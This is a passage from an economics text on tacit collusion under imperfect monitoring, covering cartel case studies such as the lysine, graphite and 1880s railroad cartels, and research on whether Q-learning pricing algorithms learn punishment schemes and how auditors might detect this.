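When firms can see each other's actions, quick reactions help collusion because a cheater has less time to profit. When they see only a noisy price, quick reactions also mean judging a rival on very little evidence. Suppose the firms begin to adjust output 100 times as often. The gain from cheating in one interval drops to a hundredth, so cheating needs to raise the chance of punishment by only a hundredth as much. But the chance of a false alarm in each interval falls roughly with the square root of the interval's length, so it drops only to about a tenth.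 With 100 times as many intervals in a year, there are about ten times as many false alarms. As the intervals get still shorter, the price wars set off by false alarms cancel out all the gains from collusion.

Waiting to judge the average price over a longer stretch does not prevent overproduction when firms can adjust output often, because they react to the early prices before the stretch is over. After a run of high prices, a firm can overproduce with little risk of setting off a price war. After low prices, both firms have a reason to cut back to avoid a war, and each expects the other to bear part of that cost. Both therefore overproduce from the beginning.

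In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, each firm would earn 12.5 percent more by splitting the monopoly profit than under Cournot competition. If the firms adjust output 100 times a year, no scheme covered by the result raises their profits by more than about 1.5 percent. If they adjust very rarely, a firm can profit from cheating for a long time before anyone responds, so the most profitable frequency is somewhere between these extremes.

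Payments between the firms do not solve the problem. If firm 1 has to pay firm 2 whenever the price is low, firm 1 has less reason to overproduce, but firm 2 has more. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, with constant costs and no binding capacity limits, such transfers cannot restore collusion as long as the amount of money the firms destroy or pay to outsiders is bounded.

The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions. If the interval is fixed, sufficiently patient firms can earn close to the full monopoly profit. Some collusion is also possible if bad news comes in sudden events, if information arrives with a delay, or if an industry survey provides an extra signal at regular intervals. The proof covers only firms that react solely to public information and do not randomize. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conjecture that it extends to strategies that also use a firm's private record of its own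 actions.

The cartel that sold lysine, an animal feed additive, found a way to detect and punish cheating even though members could not see each other's actions directly. It first tried to enforce a target price but failed, and members blamed each other for low prices. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The monthly totals identified who had cheated and replaced a continuous stream of weak evidence. This arrangement was close to fixing market shares, which Stigler thought was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts.

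In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested how reaction speed affects collusion among human players. Their subjects played a repeated quantity game with noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long players had to wait before changing output. The advantage that quick reactions give colluding players disappeared when monitoring was imperfect. This fits part of the theory but falls well short of showing that collusion becomes impossible.

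Pricing software can easily react fast enough to meet the speed condition. The theorem still does not apply to the two-dealer market, because each order goes to one dealer or the other, which gives some information about who undercut.

### Signals that only one dealer sees

If there are two dealers and an investor comes every period, a dealer that misses an order knows the other one got it. Both can keep the same record of who won, so monitoring is public even though neither sees the other's quote. Monitoring becomes private if no investor comes in some periods and a dealer without an order cannot tell whether its rival got one. Colliard and colleagues' programs faced the same uncertainty, because a client could refuse both quotes.

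Dealers with private records can disagree about whether a punishment has begun. Suppose they use the five-miss rule with ten-period wars. B wins two orders, and then no investor comes for three periods. A has now missed five times in a row and B only three times. A starts a war by quoting 0.41, while B, unaware of it, stays at 0.8. If investors arrive in the next two periods, B misses both orders, reaches five misses and starts its own war. That war ends two periods after A's, so A goes back to 0.8 while B is still quoting 0.41.

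The confusion also weakens the reason to punish. If the scheme works, A believes that B has been honest and that the five misses were bad luck. In Green and Porter's market, A would still join the price war because it would know that every other firm was about to join. Here B is probably still quoting 0.8, and a war that A starts alone is likely to provoke another from B. A may therefore do better to ignore the misses, but if B can count on that, it can undercut A without being punished.

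Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. Economists had long known conditions under which patient players can cooperate when they see the same signals. They knew little about cooperation with private signals until shortly before the survey, in which Kandori reports new work showing that it is possible in some classes of games.

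Firms' private sales records sometimes happen to give them enough common information to coordinate punishment. Jean Tirole described a market in which firms choose prices and, in some periods, no buyers come. If firms with equal prices split the buyers evenly, a firm that sells nothing knows that either nobody came or a rival undercut it. In the first case the rival also sold nothing, and in the second the rival knows that it took every sale, so both know that a price war should start. Garrod and Olczak extend this idea to firms with limited capacity and less extreme swings in demand. Each firm sees only its own sales, but all of them can tell whether at least one has sold less than its trigger amount. Dealers lose this shared knowledge if a coin toss assigns each order and investors sometimes stay away, because a dealer that wins the toss cannot know how many orders the other believes it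 has lost.

Firms that talk to each other can compare records. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce an agreement without observing any firm's prices, sales or costs. Programs that cannot communicate cannot compare records when they differ on whether a price war has begun.

### Why a cartel may prefer less information

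If firms in a cartel respond only to public information and can also coordinate on a public random event, more precise signals never lower the profits they can sustain, because the firms can always agree to act as though the signals were less precise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) restate the proof of this result in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*.

When information is private, nobody can make a firm ignore what it knows. Some cartels deliberately limited what their members knew. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales. They all saw the total, so each could work out its own market share but not anyone else's.

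Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this with a cartel that divides up markets. Every firm has a home market where its costs are lowest, and the firms agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Information about foreign markets can then hurt the cartel, because a firm can use it to choose where to invade and at what price.

One of their examples uses markets in which demand at price $p$ is either $3 - p$ or $4 - p$. If demand almost never changes, the home firm charges about 1.5 in a weak market and 2 in a strong one. An invader has a unit cost of 1. If it knows the state of demand in each market, it can charge just under 1.5 in a weak market and earn about 0.75, or just under 2 in a strong market and earn about 2, for an average of about 1.375 per market. If it thinks each market is equally likely to be weak or strong, it can expect to earn only about 1 at either price. A price just under 1.5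 wins both kinds of market, while a price just under 2 wins only strong ones. Knowing the state of demand therefore makes invasion more tempting, raising its average gain by more than a third.

Their theorem says that more precise private information never makes the market-sharing agreement easier to sustain and can make it harder, in that firms need to be more patient. It relies on strong assumptions:

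- A firm always detects entry into its home market.
- It can set the best price at home without knowing about conditions elsewhere.
- Firms know each other's costs, so they can punish an invader as harshly as possible.
- Signals about individual prices are separate from signals about sales and costs.

The first two assumptions remove the usual benefits of transparency, which are catching cheaters and setting better prices, so more information only helps cheaters. When Sugaya and Wolitzky let some invasions go unnoticed, an intermediate amount of information works best for collusion, because more information makes cheating both easier to detect and more profitable.

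Secrecy can help firms collude even if demand and costs never change. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, firm 1 must sometimes charge a low price to keep firm 2 out of its market, but will do so only if it can charge a high price soon afterward. If firm 2 could see firm 1's past prices, it would know when the high price was coming and enter then. An intermediary can tell firm 1 to alternate between low and high prices without telling firm 2 which comes next. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so it shows that the effect is possible but gives no reason to think it is common. In the historical cases, Sugaya and Wolitzky found only weak statistical evidence that cartels that divided markets also tended to share coarse data, and they do not rule out other explanations for the secrecy.

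The records of a Japanese bidding ring provide a more direct case. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) reports that when the ring's members were worried about defection, they kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the designated losers. A loser who wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid and might break the agreement without winning anything. In a model fitted to the ring's bids, having the winner randomize its secret bid raised profits by about 56 percent.

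A shared pricing algorithm could control information in a similar way. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand or costs and decides what to tell competing firms. To maximize their collusive profit, the intermediary tells them the exact state of the market when it is below a threshold, and otherwise tells them only that it is above the threshold. Firms then charge the same price across a range of conditions, and in some of those conditions the price is higher than a monopolist would choose.

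## Why market data do not reveal a punishment scheme

Economists studying collusion in theory derive prices from firms' strategies, but an outside observer has to infer the strategies from the prices. Suppose a regulator sees that two dealers both quoted 0.8 for a thousand periods. Dealers playing grim trigger would leave this record. So would two programs without memory that had never learned how profitable 0.41 is, and so would dealers in Han's market when the available quotes are 0.1 and 0.8 and neither gains by undercutting. Economists call this an identification problem. All three explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

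The argument that market data cannot establish punishment rests on four premises:

1. If firms see each other's prices and a threat works, nobody carries it out, so the record contains no punishment.
2. If firms see only noisy signals, spells of low prices do occur, but demand shocks, learning and ordinary competition cause them too.
3. A firm that cannot see what a rival did can respond only to a signal, so the statement that it punished the rival needs a further claim about what it inferred.
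4. A program without memory cannot punish at all, whatever its prices look like.

None of these holds without exception.

### Threats that nobody carries out

When the threat of punishment works, dealers do not undercut each other, so an observer cannot see how they would respond. Frequent retaliation is also ambiguous evidence of a punishment scheme, because it shows that dealers respond to undercutting but that their response has not stopped it.

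One objection, which Dorner suggests, is that restraint is itself evidence of a punishment scheme. A regulator who knows demand and costs can calculate that a dealer would gain 0.01 by undercutting today. Fear of retaliation plausibly explains why a human dealer doesn't undercut, but a Q-learning program may hold back only because the value in its table for undercutting at 0.41 is too low.

A better objection is that people and programs sometimes deviate by accident. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, a program that has been learning for a million periods still picks a random price about once every 55 periods, and some of those prices are below its usual one. Its logs would therefore contain price cuts that nothing in the market had prompted, followed by the rival's next prices. But the rival is also still learning at this stage, so its next few prices may reflect a revised table rather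 than a settled rule. The accidental price cuts stop once the programs no longer explore.

### Low prices with other causes

With noisy monitoring, price wars can break out even if nobody cheats, as in Green and Porter's model. A long enough price record should therefore contain some, but they are hard to distinguish from other periods of low prices.

A period of low prices can look like retaliation to someone who sees only that period, even when it is part of a regular cycle. Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, describes prices that Michael Noel collected at 22 gasoline stations in Toronto, twice a day for 131 days. Prices jumped, fell as stations undercut each other, sometimes to below the wholesale cost, and jumped again about a week later. Wholesale costs did not follow this pattern.

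Still, a scheme like Green and Porter's should produce a more specific pattern in prices. They should drop suddenly, stay low for several periods regardless of demand, and then recover. Economists' best-known attempt to find this pattern concerns American railroads in the 1880s.

### The railroad cartel

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) examined the Joint Executive Committee, a then-legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Ellison (2022) explains that its organizer, Albert Fink, had people count the cars leaving Chicago, so the members knew each other's shipments. They could not see whether a member was secretly charging less than the official rate. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms see the price but not each other's output.

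Porter had 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886: the official rate, the total grain shipped, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried grain more cheaply until the water froze. Leaving out some details, his model has one equation for demand and one for pricing:

$$\log Q_t = \alpha_0 - \alpha_1 \log p_t + \alpha_2 L_t + u_t$$

$$\log p_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log Q_t + \beta_2 I_t + v_t$$

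Here $Q_t$ is the quantity shipped in week $t$ and $p_t$ is the rate. $L_t$ is 1 when the lakes are open, $I_t$ is 1 when the cartel is cooperating and 0 during a price war, and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are random shocks. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_2$, measures how much cooperation raises the rate at a given level of shipments.

Porter's demand and pricing equations both contain price and quantity, so to estimate them he needed one variable that directly shifts only demand and another that directly shifts only pricing. Open water takes traffic away from the railroads, but Porter assumes it does not change how they set rates. A switch from cooperation to a price war changes the rate but not how much grain shippers want to send at any given rate.

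Porter obtained $I_t$ in two ways. He first took it from press reports of price wars, then treated it as unknown and estimated the split between cooperative and war weeks that best explained the data. The second method depends on an assumption about the shocks, because prices that cluster around two levels could come from two pricing regimes with small shocks or from a single regime whose shocks cluster around two values. Porter could distinguish these explanations using the data only because he assumed that the shocks follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak.

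When weeks were classified by press reports, rates were about 46 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in war weeks. When they were classified by the estimated regimes, the difference was about 72 percent. The pricing equation also fitted far better, partly because the method classifies weeks using the same prices that the equation is then used to explain. Porter tested and rejected the hypothesis that the railroads never switched regimes. The raw figures are also hard to attribute to costs, since the official rate fell from 35 cents per hundred pounds to 16 within a week at the start of one war.

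Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-estimated the model, letting each week's regime depend on the previous week's. He estimated that a cooperative week was followed by another about 97 percent of the time, and that a war had about a 7 percent chance of ending in any given week. These estimates imply that cooperative spells lasted about 38 weeks on average and wars about 14, so low prices came in long stretches, as the theory predicts.

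Ellison also allowed demand shocks to persist from week to week, which considerably changed how collusive the cooperative weeks appeared. If rates during wars roughly equaled cost, Porter's estimates imply that the "cooperative" rate was about what railroads would charge under ordinary Cournot competition, while Ellison's imply a rate close to the monopoly level. The evidence for two regimes is therefore much firmer than the evidence on how far the higher rate exceeded the competitive level.

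### Which outside records helped

The press reports came from the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune*, and Porter did not consider them very reliable. Lee and Porter (1984) developed a method that uses such records while allowing for errors in them. Lee and Porter again found that the railroads had reverted to noncooperative behavior and that prices fell significantly when they did.

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added a third source, an 1893 Senate report that shows when the cartel's rate departed from the one recommended for all railroads. Of 328 weeks, 203 were stable according to the press reports, 246 according to Porter's estimates and 251 according to the Senate report. The sources disagreed most in 1885, with 12 stable weeks in the press reports, 26 in Porter's estimates and 24 in the Senate report.

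The close match between Porter's estimates and the Senate report is reassuring about when rates were low. But the report identifies instability from the rates themselves, so it does not independently confirm why they fell. Other researchers have explained the same weeks quite differently:

- Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, connect the price cuts to the number of weeks left before the lakes reopened, along with demand shocks and entry by new firms. If they are right, the lakes affected how the railroads set rates as well as demand, contrary to Porter's assumption.
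- *The JEC Revisited* treats the wars as breakdowns of a cartel whose members carried heavy debts. It contrasts them with the express companies of the period, all of them creditors, whose cartel had no breakdowns.

A breakdown in cooperation and a punishment can look identical in weekly prices. In both cases, rates collapse, stay low for some months and recover once the railroads cooperate again. The collapse is a punishment only if the prospect of it had kept the members from cheating beforehand.

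### From signals to punishment

Firms that cannot see each other's prices respond to signals such as missed orders, so a price war that follows an undercut is not necessarily a punishment for it. Suppose dealer A starts a price war after missing five orders in a row, and dealer B undercut A on one of them. Without the undercut, a coin toss would have decided that order, and A would have lost it half the time, so the war would have started anyway in half of such cases.

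A need not believe that B cheated, either. If A initially put the chance that B always undercuts at 1 percent, and otherwise expected B to match its quote, five misses in a row should raise that estimate only to about 24 percent. A Q-learning dealer would quote low after a run of misses because its table maps those misses to a low quote, without estimating whether B cheated.

One can object that beliefs don't matter, because Green and Porter's price wars deter overproduction even though every firm knows that nobody has cheated. An observer would then need to know how much a deviation raises the chance of a war. But if every firm complies, market data show only how often wars start without a deviation. Estimating how often they would start after one requires information from outside the data.

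Ellison looked for evidence of a punishment scheme in the ordinary fluctuations of the railroad data. A railroad could have an unusually large share of the traffic one week because it gave secret discounts or because many shippers happened to be sending grain to its terminus. If Fink could not tell the difference, his reaction to a week of chance demand shows how he would have reacted to secret discounts. Price wars did seem more likely to start after a week in which one railroad had an unusually large share, but the statistical evidence was marginal.

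The estimated reaction was also too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that gained 10 percent of the market through secret discounts would have raised the chance of a war by only a few percent, so it would have done better to cheat. In his later lecture, Ellison offers several possible reasons. Fink may have been too slow to declare price wars, in which case the members had good reason to cheat and probably did. Ellison found periods of suspiciously high recorded demand, which are some evidence of secret price cuts. Or Fink may have watched for something that Ellison's measures captured only roughly. The official rates could also give the wrong start date for a war if members were already undercutting them.

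More elaborate statistics would not help much, because the data contain only between 8 and 11 price wars. Ellison regrets not trying an approach that later researchers have used. It assumes that the punishments were strong enough to deter cheating and then estimates which trigger best fits the data. This might well identify Fink's rule if he had an effective one, but it cannot show that he had one, because it assumes that the punishments deterred cheating.

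Mariuzzo and Walsh read Ellison as having found little evidence that market shares set off the price wars, and their own results are similar. In their data, unstable periods followed surprises in New York grain prices, which affected all the railroads at once. They consider this consistent with Green and Porter's theory, in which a shock that no firm caused can start a war. But we would expect the same pattern if bad surprises simply made the cartel collapse. Ellison's 1994 conclusion that his estimates give "some support" to the theory seems about right.

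### Programs that punish themselves

An auditor who could establish that a frozen program has no memory would know, without interpreting any prices, that it cannot punish. Similarly, for the simple market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, Harrington proposed prohibiting programs whose prices depend on a rival's past prices. He did not recommend this rule for real markets, where ordinary competitors also have good reasons to look at rivals' prices.

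Such a check can miss reward-punishment behavior even in the simple market. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning programs that were given only their own previous price. He used a version of the standard market with stronger competition and five possible prices, so each program's table had 25 cells. Over 100 runs, average prices ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

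Courthoud then made one program undercut its rival for a single period. The rival could not observe the cut and did not change its price. The first program reacted to its own low price by charging even less in the following periods, and then returned to the high price. Its profit rose in the period of the cut, then fell below normal because it had punished itself with these further cuts.

A small change to the dealer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dealers can also quote 0.1, and that dealer A sees only its own last quote. A has learned to quote 0.8 after 0.8, 0.1 after 0.41, and 0.8 after 0.1. B always quotes 0.8. If A tries 0.41 once and then follows its table, it earns 0.41, then 0.1, then 0.4 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, these earnings are worth about 7.73, compared with 8 for staying at 0.8, so undercutting looks like a mistake.

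A could safely undercut forever, which would be worth 8.2, because B never reacts. To discover this, A would have to try 0.41 and then, in the next period, try something other than the 0.1 in its table. If it explores 1 percent of the time, it makes two random choices in a row only about once in 10,000 periods. According to Courthoud, this is why the behavior is stable. Late in training, programs test almost only single-period deviations, and the self-punishment works against those.

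Whether this is collusion depends on which of Harrington's accounts one uses. His 2018 definition does not specify who punishes, and Courthoud concludes that his own programs meet it, though he calls the result puzzling and open to debate. Harrington's later argument requires one firm's price today to affect the other firms' prices tomorrow, which does not happen here. The later account seems better because nothing outside the program stops it from undercutting, which makes it more like the dealer that undervalues 0.41 than like a cartel member.

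Courthoud's follow-up supports this. He froze one program and let the other explore again from scratch. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy, and the same happened with programs that could see each other's prices. When the frozen rival always charged the Nash price, retraining changed nothing. He proposes retraining one program against a frozen rival as a test for collusion.

Firms would not want to retrain working software for an auditor, and their rivals would have to keep their strategies fixed during the retraining, so Courthoud also designed a version of the test that needs only one program's past records. It treats the program's random exploration as a series of natural experiments. For each combination of situation and price, the test takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, then calculates the best strategy those records imply. In the simulations,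 the recalculated strategies were more competitive when the programs had settled on high prices, and did not improve on the original when the rival always charged the Nash price. The profit results were less clear, because the new strategy did not earn significantly more for programs that saw each other's prices. Courthoud attributes this to fitting the strategy too closely to a few observations.

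Both versions detect whether a program could do better against its current rival, not whether deviations are punished. Courthoud's only competitive comparison was a rival that always charged the Nash price. A dealer without memory that is stuck at 0.8 would appear collusive because a retrained rival could easily profit from it, although it cannot punish anyone. Two dealers playing grim trigger would not appear collusive, because neither can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to the threat.

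## Forcing a deviation when prices are visible

In a simulation, researchers can make one seller cut its price and record how the other responds, which Ellison could not do with the railroads. They can freeze the programs first, so that any response comes from a rule the programs had already learned. Because a Q-learning program's table gives its price for every situation, they can also look up what it would charge in situations that never arise in normal play.

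### One forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known forced-deviation test, using the standard market with 15 possible prices and programs with a one-period memory. They trained 1,000 pairs of programs until their behaviour settled, then made one program in each pair undercut the other for one period, at the price that maximised its profit in that period. After that period, both programs followed their learned rules.

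On average the rival cut its price too, and prices then gradually recovered, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that undercut earned lower discounted profits than if it had kept its usual price. Other price cuts gave similar results. For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54 whether the cut was large or small, and the undercutter lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

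Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a reward-punishment scheme in Harrington's sense. The scheme they observed was never grim trigger. Programs that explore will sooner or later undercut by accident, and two grim-trigger programs would then be stuck at low prices until further accidents ended the punishment.

Calvano and colleagues had other evidence of punishment. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses mattered much less, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. Across different learning settings, the rival's price cut tended to be deeper where the profit gain was higher, with a correlation of about 0.76. After a small forced cut, both programs cut prices further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would do this, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not. The further cut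 does rule out a smooth drift, but prices set from a table of 225 separate entries can move in any direction, so it may not be a punishment.

The programs respond with an average price of 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, which is harder to interpret. A short-sighted competitor that expected its rival's new price to last would charge about 1.59 after a cut to 1.74 and about 1.46 after a cut to 1.43. The programs' response is therefore harsher than ordinary competition after a small cut and milder after a deep one. This uniformity resembles Abreu's simple penal code, which applies the same punishment to every deviation. But responses vary a great deal across the many pairs of programs, and responses unrelated to the size of the cut would also produce the same average after every cut.

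### Price wars after a price rise

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that aggressive price wars also follow when a program raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) confirmed this in an audit of 1,024 pairs of trained programs. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average.

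A human cartel would have no reason to punish a price increase. If both firms charge 1.775 and one raises its price to 1.925, that firm loses about 0.06 in profit that period and its rival gains about 0.07. The rival should welcome the increase, and the lost profit already gives the first firm a reason not to repeat it.

Epivent and Lambin also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the programs could choose prices further below the Nash price, and the programs then punished moves up toward it. Such programs seem to punish departures from whatever prices they have settled on, whether or not those prices are profitable.

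The theory of repeated games allows firms to punish price rises as well as undercuts. A trigger rule may respond to any departure from the agreed path, and firms lose no profit by threatening to punish price rises if nobody ever raises a price. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is consistent with equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also do not treat it as a refutation. But it weakens the original inference. The price war after an undercut looked like punishment partly because a cartel needs to deter undercutting, yet the same war follows a price rise, which a cartel doesn't need to deter.

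### A market with two prices

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the menu to the Nash price and the monopoly price. That leaves four possible situations and 16 possible rules for each firm, so they could check all 256 pairs of rules. Once exploration has ended and the programs are patient enough, three rules form an equilibrium when both firms use them. One always charges the low price and another is grim trigger. The third, called win-stay, lose-shift, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise.

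They then constructed a pair of rules that passes the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. Firm 1 charges the low price only after it has undercut firm 2. Firm 2 charges the low price only after firm 1 has undercut it. Suppose an experimenter forces firm 1 to undercut in period 1:

| Period | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | high | 0.338 |
| 1 | low (forced) | high | 0.368 |
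| 2 | low | low | 0.223 |
| 3 | high | high | 0.338 |

Firm 1 gains 0.030 from the price cut and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. The price record shows an undercut, a price war and a return to high prices. But firm 1 never responds when firm 2 undercuts, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 every period.

den Boer and colleagues conclude that the price pattern cannot establish a collusive equilibrium. They are right, but firm 2's rule does punish firm 1, so this is half of a punishment scheme. Forcing firm 2 to undercut would expose the other half, because firm 1 would not react and the cut would pay. If pairs like this were common, a test that picked either firm at random would find many more profitable cuts than Calvano and colleagues did.

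den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learning programs in the two-price market. About 41 percent of pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift and 2 percent with grim trigger, while 4 percent always charged the low price. The other 53 percent were not in equilibrium at all. Still, both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs without a collusive equilibrium. More exploration helped somewhat: when it faded ten times as slowly, the share of pairs in one of the two collusive equilibria rose to 54 percent, and slowing it tenfold again made almost no difference.

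These figures undermine the claim that the programs systematically learn collusive strategies, at least with two prices, but many pairs may still have learned real punishment. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also studies a market simple enough for the programs' rules to be interpreted, reports that Q-learning programs learn to punish deviations and that the most successful learn win-stay, lose-shift.

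They also objected that Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages, which could hide pairs that behaved quite differently. In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso settled this point in favour of the original result by examining each pair separately. They found that the rival cut its price after an undercut in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and that both prices later returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

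### The most profitable deviation

A forced one-period price cut tests only one way of deviating. Afterwards, the program that made the cut returns to its learned rule, which may work badly in an unfamiliar situation. Calvano and colleagues noticed that after a small cut, the program lowers its price further as soon as it can set its own price again, and remarked that it seems almost to take part in its own punishment. Courthoud observed programs that did this even though their rivals never reacted. A firm that planned its deviation would not have to follow the learned rule.

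To find out whether any deviation pays, a researcher has to consider every possible plan. With 15 prices and 225 situations there are $15^{225}$ rules a program could follow, far too many to try. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got around this by freezing one program and treating its partner's problem as a decision for a single firm. If the last pair of prices was $s$ and the frozen program responds to it with price $f(s)$, the most its partner can earn from then on satisfies

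$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta V(p, f(s))\right].$$

The partner chooses $p$, earns the profit $\pi$ at prices $p$ and $f(s)$, and moves to a new situation in which those were the last prices. A computer can solve these 225 equations exactly. The solution accounts for all of the frozen program's future reactions, including any price war.

They first repeated the original test and got nearly the same result. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the undercutter gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later.

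The best plan, however, raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could against their partner, and only one pair consisted of two such programs. In a pair that charges 1.775, undercutting a partner that never reacted would raise profit by only about 10 percent, so the best plans must often do more than avoid punishment. Presumably they lead the partner into situations where it charges even more than usual, and undercut it there.

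Calvano and colleagues had reported very different results. They found that about half of their pairs were in a Nash equilibrium, that the average program gave up only 0.2 percent of its profit, and that even a smart opponent would have little scope to exploit one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let a program change one price and then assumed it would return to its own rule. This seems plausible, since Calvano and colleagues say they solved a system of linear equations, which would be linear only if the program's later choices were fixed. The figure of about half also covers only situations that arise in normal play. If no single price change raises profit in any situation, a longer series of changes can't raise it either, but checking only the usual situations is not enough to rule out a profitable series. When Calvano and colleagues checked every situation, they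 very rarely found an equilibrium, although the average loss was still below 2 percent.

Differences in training explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for a fixed two million periods and reset the prices every 10,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues let each pair run without interruption until it settled. In the audit, five pairs were retrained in the original way. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the typical gain under that procedure.

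### Other signs of a punishment scheme

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the frozen programs for a punishment scheme in several other ways and did not find one. Some of these tests are more informative than others.

Two frozen programs with a one-period memory always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way, and there are only 225 price pairs, so their prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, or 89 percent, every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle of prices, called an attractor. Prices in these pairs would recover after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Calvano and colleagues had already found that 92 percent of their sessions returned to the usual prices from every starting point, and took this as a sign that the programs restart cooperation reliably.

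For comparison, the audit also tested programs whose tables were filled with random numbers. Pairs of these programs returned to their earlier prices after a forced price cut 70 percent of the time, in about 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time and took about five periods. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme, because programs that have learned nothing often return to it too.

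A single attractor is not evidence against punishment either, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this their pivotal test. Two win-stay, lose-shift programs in the two-price market also return to high prices from every starting point. If one undercuts, both then charge the low price for one period and return to the high one. These strategies form an equilibrium with a real punishment if the discount factor is above about 0.27.

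The audit also compared each program's responses with the best short-term response to its rival's last price. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.18 and ranging from −0.70 to 0.84. This suggests that the programs are not simply competing period by period. It is weaker evidence about punishment, because a penal code that set the same low price after every cut would not track the best response closely either.

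In another check, each trained program faced an opponent that played grim trigger and began by charging a high price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it and set off a permanent price war. So most had learned nothing general about opponents who punish. But this check tests whether a program responds to threats, not whether it makes them. Also, a program that had settled on a different price with its training partner would have faced an unfamiliar situation from the start.

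Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables the same size as those of the trained programs. One rule punished for as long as its rival undercut, and the other punished forever. Both worked as intended, so small memory does not explain why the audit found no such rule among the trained programs.

### New partners

Calvano and colleagues also separated their trained programs and paired each with one it had not trained against, leaving learning on but turning exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. As the programs adapted, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

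Because the programs kept learning, this does not show what they would have done with the rules they had already learned. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn repeated the exercise with 20 possible prices and programs that had stopped learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, programs paired with unfamiliar partners went back to Nash prices on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to the partner it trained with. High prices survived among programs that saw only their own last price. This makes sense because a rule that ignores the rival, like those of Courthoud's self-punishing programs, works the same way with any partner.

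The 2026 audit did the same on the 15-price menu, using 2,000 random pairings of frozen programs. The collusion index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7 percent of the new pairs priced below the Nash level.

Such a collapse does not necessarily mean that the programs lacked a punishment scheme. Suppose one grim-trigger dealer is used to a price of 0.8 and another to 0.7. When they meet, each treats the other's price as a deviation and starts to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly answer this objection by matching programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index still fell to 0.138.

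They calculated these figures by starting each new pair from all 225 possible situations. Two programs that were both used to charging 1.78 would keep doing so if they started there. From other starting points, the new pairs mostly failed to return to high prices, so the return depended on both members of the original pair. This is evidence against each program having learned a general rule for punishing and forgiving, but the original partners may have jointly learned a rule that worked only between them.

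### Which deviations retaliation deters

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who criticise the 2020 result, agree with its defenders that retaliation makes a one-period undercut unprofitable. They also accept that it may help to stabilise prices against such naive deviations. But they deny that this amounts to a punishment scheme, because in the tradition of Friedman and Abreu a scheme must make every deviation unprofitable.

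The programs do try one-period price cuts whenever they explore, so the claim that high prices last because they never try to deviate goes too far. If the rival retaliates, the program ends up in a less valuable situation and lowers its estimate of the cut's value. Retaliation can therefore keep a learning program from switching to lower prices, although it would not deter a firm that worked out the best plan. Late in training, the programs almost never try longer sequences of deviations like those in Courthoud's experiment, which are the ones the audit found to be profitable.

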